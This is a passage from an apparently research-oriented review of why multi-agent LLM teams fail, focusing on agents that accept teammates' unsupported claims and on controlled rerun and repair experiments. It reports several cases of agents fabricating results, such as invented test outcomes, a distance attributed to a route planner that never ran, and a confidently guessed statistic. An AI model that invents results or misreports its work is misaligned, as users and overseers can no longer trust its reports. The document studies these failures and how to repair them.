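| The receiver could check it | A log, a tool or an agent that the receiver could consult in time | Debates without sources |
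| The receiver acts on it unchecked | A later step that depends on the claim | Agents that mention a claim or pass it on with a warning |

Suppose another assistant tells the buyer's assistant that Darius is happy with the expensive gluten-free brisket, without having read anything to support that, and the buyer's assistant orders it. This case meets all four conditions: the claim is unsupported, it came from a teammate, the buyer's assistant could have checked it by messaging Darius's assistant, and it acted on the claim.

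Paliskara and colleagues' procedure already covers the first condition and most of the second, since their judge reconstructs what information each speaker had and notes where a claim came from. Someone would need to extend it to the receiver, have humans annotate at least part of the sample, and report agreement separately for each condition. I expect the third condition to be the hardest to agree on, because reasonable people differ on how much checking a busy agent should do.

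A case can meet all four conditions even if accepting the claim didn't cause the failure. To test whether it did, the researchers would restart the run at the receiver's turn and replace the false message with what the speaker could honestly have written, such as "I haven't run the tests". This would give the receiver the information it would have got by checking. Restarting there, instead of at the speaker's turn, preserves the speaker's earlier work, including any bad patch hidden by the invented test result.

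Researchers would also have to restart the same runs with the false message left in, because agent teams can fail once and succeed the next time by chance. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes without changing anything, the Opus 5 teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time and the Sonnet 5 teams 30.3%. Without this comparison, a study would have credited the correction with fixing nearly half of the Opus 5 teams' failures, even if it had no effect.

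If $p_0$ is the success rate with the false message and $p_1$ the rate with the honest one, the fraction of failures that the correction prevents is

$$a = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

provided that it never makes a successful run fail. With $p_0$ at 45.5% and $p_1$ at 70%, $a$ is about 45%. If a fifth of all failed runs met the four conditions, acceptance would then account for about 9% of failures.

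For the sample size, we can use the standard formula for estimating a percentage, where $p$ is the expected share and $d$ the margin of error:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

If 10% of failed traces meet the four conditions, a random sample of about 384 would estimate that share to within three percentage points 95% of the time. About 38 of the sampled traces would meet the conditions. The reruns add their own uncertainty. Ten reruns of each kind would be too few to draw a conclusion about any single trace, but 38 traces would give 380 of each kind, enough to detect an average gain of roughly ten points.

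Reading 384 traces would take one person about 175 hours at the pace of Who&When's annotators, and quite possibly much longer if the logs were as long as MAST's. Relying on a model to label them all would be risky, because false positives could inflate the estimate. On average, o1 wrongly flagged 3% of the traces that lacked a given MAST failure mode. At that rate, false positives alone would add almost three percentage points if the true share of traces with an accepted unsupported claim were 10%.

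The 1,048 MAST-Data traces with verified outcomes include 865 failures, which is enough to sample from. Describing only those 865 would require a sample of about 267. But most of them come from older models, and the first condition is hard to judge when logs don't record what each agent had in its context. New runs that record each agent's full input would be better. They should include more than one kind of team, because a pooled figure would depend on the mix of teams, as MAST's percentages do. Comparing the kinds of team would require about 384 failures from each.

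Reading some successful runs as well would show whether agents accept unchecked claims just as often when the team succeeds. If they do, making agents check everything will add a lot of unnecessary work. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and one set of instructions told them that a colleague who had looked for a free slot and found none "is telling you the truth". With these instructions, Sonnet 5 teams handled 82.9% of the urgent patients correctly, up from 65.3%. The other instructions in the set may account for most of the improvement, but the clinic had no free slots, so agents were right to believe a colleague who reported finding none.

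## What happens when the failures are repaired

If a labeled fault caused a run to fail, repairing the fault should make the run succeed. Suppose an annotator labels a failed run as missing a check, and a developer adds the check. If the check catches a bug and the agents then deliver a working program, that is better evidence about the cause than agreement between annotators, who can agree on a label that has nothing to do with the failure. If the program still doesn't work, the missing check was at most one of several problems.

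In practice, most repairs change more than the marked fault, and agent teams sometimes succeed on a second try without any repair.

### MAST's two case studies

Cemri and colleagues made two changes to ChatDev and tested each on 32 programming tasks, such as a body mass index calculator and a two-player chess game. First, they rewrote the agents' roles. ChatDev's chief product officer had sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive too early, a failure listed in MAST as breaking a role (1.2), so the new prompts let only the senior agent end a conversation. They also instructed the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. Second, they added a review loop, in which work continued until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review or the team reached a limit on rounds.

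In AG2, a student agent and an assistant that can run code solve maths problems together. Cemri and colleagues tried a longer prompt that asks for step-by-step verification before the final answer. They also replaced the pair with three agents: one reasons without tools, one writes and runs code, and a verifier reviews their work and decides when to stop. They ran each version six times on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems altered to trip up models.

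| Version | ChatDev, 32 tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New arrangement | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

ChatDev completed 8 of the 32 tasks originally, 11 with clearer roles and 13 with the review loop. These gains are large in proportion but rest on few tasks. Even if the review loop lost none of the original eight, only five results changed. If the loop made no difference and each of those five was equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. Under the same assumptions, the three results that changed with clearer roles would all go the same way one time in four. HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, adds little evidence, since the gains there were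 about one and three problems.

It is also unclear which failures the changes repaired. The new ChatDev prompts combined the rule about ending conversations with the advice on edge cases, so we can't attribute the gain to fixing the role-breaking that motivated the rule. The paper's main text attributes the larger gain to checking the program against the task's overall goal, while its appendix describes the loop. These could be parts of the same change, but the check would help by finding errors and the loop by giving the agents more chances to fix them.

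The AG2 results are more reliable because Cemri and colleagues repeated the experiments. With GPT-4, AG2 solved an average of ten more of the 200 problems when given the better prompt. The separate verifier raised the share solved by less than one percentage point, and that gain could easily be chance, since a Wilcoxon test, which compares results by rank, gave a p-value of 0.4. With GPT-4o, each change raised the share by more than four points, with a p-value of 0.03. If they paired the repetitions, that is the lowest p-value a two-sided test can give with six pairs, so every repetition must have improved.

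Still, verification may not be why the better prompt helped. The prompt also told the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked the data needed to solve it, which the original prompt didn't mention. If some of the altered problems lack data, as this instruction suggests, part of the gain may come from the agents knowing how to answer them.

The separate verifier is the change most relevant to whether agents accept unsupported claims, because it is meant to question its teammates' work, whereas the better prompt is mainly an instruction to check one's own. But the new arrangement also removed the reasoning agent's tools. The weak result with GPT-4 could mean that the verifier accepted bad solutions, or that it caught some but the new division of labour led to other bad solutions.

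Cemri and colleagues also counted failure modes before and after the changes. Both changes reduced the counts, and the researchers conclude that rearranging the agents was more effective than rewriting the prompts in both systems. In AG2, however, the new arrangement, which included a verifier, solved no more problems than the improved prompt with either model, and clearly fewer with GPT-4. The better choice for AG2 therefore depends on whether a developer compares failure counts or problems solved.

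*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* concludes that its changes to ChatDev "do not constitute substantial improvements" and that simple fixes of this kind work inconsistently. It recommends more thorough fixes but doesn't test them, including verification designed for each field, standard message formats, and agents that act only when their confidence is high enough. The confidence threshold seems doubtful if it relies on stated confidence, which rose more in the debates that ended with a wrong answer than in those that ended with a right one.

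### Why a plain rerun is the necessary control

Cemri and colleagues ran all the tasks before and after each change. Testing repairs on only the failed runs takes less compute, but it makes any repair look better than it is.

Suppose a team has a 50% chance of completing each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 50 of them on the first try. If we rerun those 50 without changing anything, about 25 will succeed, so a useless repair applied to the same 50 would appear to rescue about 25 runs. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because many of the first failures were just bad luck.

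Rerunning failed tasks unchanged shows how many would have succeeded without a repair. This share has to be measured, because it depends on how much of the failure was due to chance and how much to the difficulty of the task. Among the failed orders in the last section, 45.5% succeeded on an unchanged rerun with Opus 5. In *Repair or Resample?*, which studies failures on web tasks, only 6.9% succeeded within three reruns.

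Random variation between runs can also make a harmless change look harmful. The same study repeated 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even though the model ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make its output as predictable as possible. If someone had made a trivial edit before repeating the runs, they could have blamed the edit for those failures.

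A rerun can also succeed without repairing the failure. In one task, the team had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and none of its attempts found the weather data. In two attempts after receiving feedback on its first answer, the team replied that it couldn't determine the rate. In the plain rerun, it answered 30% but acknowledged that it was relying on general historical patterns. Because 30% was correct, the benchmark counted this unsupported claim as a success and the two more honest attempts as failures.

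### Repairing the step where the fault appears

*Repair or Resample?* is the most direct test so far of whether failure categories like MAST's help with repair. Three teams, built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One and all running on DeepSeek-v4-flash, each attempted the same 200 web tasks once. The paper's collection includes 536 of the 600 runs as confirmed failures.

Software records every model response and tool result during a run. To repair a failed run, it restarts the team, feeds it the recorded responses and results up to a chosen step, adds an instruction, and lets the agents continue live. Everything before the repair is therefore the same as in the failed run, so chance can only affect what comes after.

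The study condenses MAST's failure modes into four categories, each with its own instruction:

- If an agent has broken a constraint, the instruction identifies the conflict and asks for an alternative that complies.
- If the agents are repeating themselves, it asks for an action that makes progress.
- If a problem that arose during the run is still unresolved, it requires the agents to resolve it before they continue.
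- If the plan, the action and the outcome don't match, it asks for a decision that reconciles them.

Fixed rules and a judge model check each step for these symptoms. When a step looks suspicious enough, the software goes back to it and adds the matching instruction. The table compares this targeted repair with the alternatives.

| Repair | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious step, with the matching instruction | 1 | 20.15% |
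| Random step, without information on symptoms | 1 | 3.73% |
| Last step, without information on symptoms | 1 | 1.31% |
| Unchanged rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the team reflects on its failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | up to 3 | 3.73% |

The targeted repair rescued 108 of the 536 runs in one try, while rerunning them unchanged rescued 37 in three tries. The targeted repair also did best in each of the three frameworks. The random-step control shows that restarting in the middle of a run doesn't help much by itself. Reflection and criticism did worse than no advice, so comparing the targeted repair only with them would have overstated its advantage.

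This is fairly strong evidence that finding a suspicious step and giving advice about it can repair a run. It is weaker evidence for the failure categories, because the experiment tested the choice of step and the choice of instruction together. A further test could give the wrong instruction at the right step, for example by telling an agent that broke a constraint to stop repeating itself. If that worked equally well, the repairs would depend on where the advice was given and not on the category of failure.

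About 80% of the failures remained after repair. The judge model may have picked the wrong step or category, a later fault may have made the run fail, or the task may have been too hard for the model. The repair rate therefore doesn't reliably measure the share of failures that these categories explain.

It also doesn't measure how often agents accept claims, since none of the four categories is about believing a teammate. Unsupported claims do occur in these runs. In one, Magentic-One reported a distance as though it came from a route planner, but it had received no result from one. In another case, three replays from the same recorded history gave three different unsupported answers, with no tool call in between. So an agent asked to rewrite its message may invent something else, which is a reason to test acceptance by substituting an honest message, as the last section proposed.

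### Unread messages and missing priorities

Paliskara and colleagues reran the last section's failed orders and bookings, both with and without changes to the checkout. The table gives the share of these episodes in which the team then honoured the user's request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
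| The same block, plus notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Compared with the unchanged rerun, putting a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference.

Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages prevented about half of the failures that would otherwise have recurred with Opus 5 and 46% of those with Sonnet 5, by the formula from the last section. Paliskara and colleagues say only that this result is consistent with agents checking out too early. That seems slightly too cautious for these reruns, since the change was narrow and the experiment had a proper control.

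This repair blocks agents from checking out until they have read their messages, but it doesn't stop them from believing false ones. It probably exposes them to more of their teammates' fabricated claims, yet the teams did much better with it. Accepting false claims may still have caused some of the remaining failures, but failing to read true ones seems to have been the bigger problem in these episodes.

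The acknowledgements come closer to testing whether agents accept a teammate's unsupported claims. If an item's owner has to acknowledge a change, a third assistant's false claim about what the owner wants should do less damage. Acknowledgements added a further 6 points for Opus 5 and 10 for Sonnet 5, but the confidence intervals overlap. They could also stop an agent from changing someone's order on its own initiative, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that the agent had accepted a false claim.

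A lead did not help in the checkout experiment, but it did in another, where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Without a lead, nobody decided whose jobs mattered most, and every version of the team with a lead did better than the one without.

In a related experiment, four agents competed to get their users' code merged before a deadline. Ordinary teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. Teams with a lead, a list of priorities and an early decision to drop the last item reached 97%. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priorities but no lead, so they had lacked priorities rather than a lead. Testing parts of a successful repair separately gives better evidence of the cause than the size of the improvement does.

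In the clinic experiment, agents did better by using more of what they heard, so making agents trust each other less may not always help. Paliskara and colleagues replaced the instruction to "look once, then act" with one to act on information about a patient even if it came through another caller, such as a relative. Sonnet 5 teams then handled 91.8% of urgent patients correctly, compared with the 82.9% reported in the last section. However, the experiment didn't include callers who gave wrong information.

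### Documents, larger teams and early warnings

Pitre and colleagues compared debates on the same questions in which the teams differed in one aspect of their design. The biggest improvement came from retrieval, meaning the documents that, as we saw, cut failures on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 33 to 44 points. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Their accuracy figures show the same contrast:

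| Questions | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, without documents | 39% | 34% | 37% |
| HotpotQA, with documents | 74% | 77% | 76% |
| MuSiQue, without documents | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| MuSiQue, with documents | 53% | 50% | 53% |

The larger teams did no better, which is a little surprising because they also included additional models, among them the largest in the study. Teams of seven made fewer reasoning errors than teams of three, but they more often overrode a correct minority and more often failed to recover after an agent gave no answer. Putting a supervisor in charge made teams switch back and forth less, but it didn't reduce failures overall either. If Pitre and colleagues had counted only the faults that became less common, some of the changes would have looked like repairs.

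Premature consensus became less common with retrieval, as we would expect if agents were using the documents to check each other's claims. But documents also help an agent find the right answer by itself, before it has heard from anyone, and teams that start with the right answer have less to correct. An experiment could separate the two effects by handing out the documents only after the first round. For now, the result is about failure in general and doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

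Retrieval made consensus faults, a broader group that also includes drifting answers, less common overall. But among the debates that still failed, these faults made up a higher proportion in teams with tools, so a reader who looked only at the proportions would think retrieval had made the teams worse.

Pitre and colleagues also trained a model to give early warnings. It looks at how the agents' answers and confidence change, without reading their messages, and predicts whether a particular fault will begin in the next round. They report improvements in accuracy of 3 to 20 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for improvements in the teams' answers. The figures are for the accuracy of the warnings, compared with never giving one:

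| Fault | Never warning | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 56% | 66% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 55% | 58% |
| Failed recovery after an agent gave no answer | 69% | 89% |

Nobody acted on the warnings, so no debate was repaired. Acting on them might not help much with premature consensus, the failure most relevant to accepting a teammate's unsupported claim. The model caught 69% of the debates with premature consensus, but 40% of its warnings were false alarms. Even correct warnings would often interrupt a team that was about to agree on the right answer, since premature consensus was about equally common in successful and failed debates.

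### Checking results before teammates use them

The repair that most directly addresses agents' acceptance of unsupported claims is to check each agent's output before the next agent uses it. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while the team is working. It breaks the user's request into the results each agent must produce, and sets conditions a result must meet before another agent can rely on it.

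In one example, a team of agents plans a trip for a family of five on a budget of $3,000. One agent chooses the cities, another finds accommodation and transport, and a third puts the plan together. The plan combines $2,880 for accommodation with $720 for transport. Both figures are correct, but together they exceed the budget by $600, and none of the accommodation already found is both suitable for the family and cheap enough. The system therefore keeps the route and transport and starts a new search for accommodation.

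Across 9,000 tasks and 30 applications, the system raised accuracy from 58.01% to 84.76% while using an estimated 18% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Sun and colleagues also tested four other repair methods. The best reached 63.48%, but two lowered accuracy to 48.39% and 50.41%, so more supervision does not always help.

The main comparison covers all tasks, not only the failures, so regression to the mean can't explain the gain of nearly 27 points. But the system also gives agents extra attempts when a result fails its check, and none of the four methods it was compared with is a plain rerun. A fairer control would use the same number of extra tokens to repeat randomly chosen steps.

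We also can't tell how much of the gain comes from stopping unsupported claims, because the checks also catch cut-off messages, missing information and correct results that don't fit together, as in the trip. Researchers could count the unsupported results that the system rejected, then rerun each case with the result passed to the next agent anyway. This would show how many of the failures depended on accepting unsupported results.
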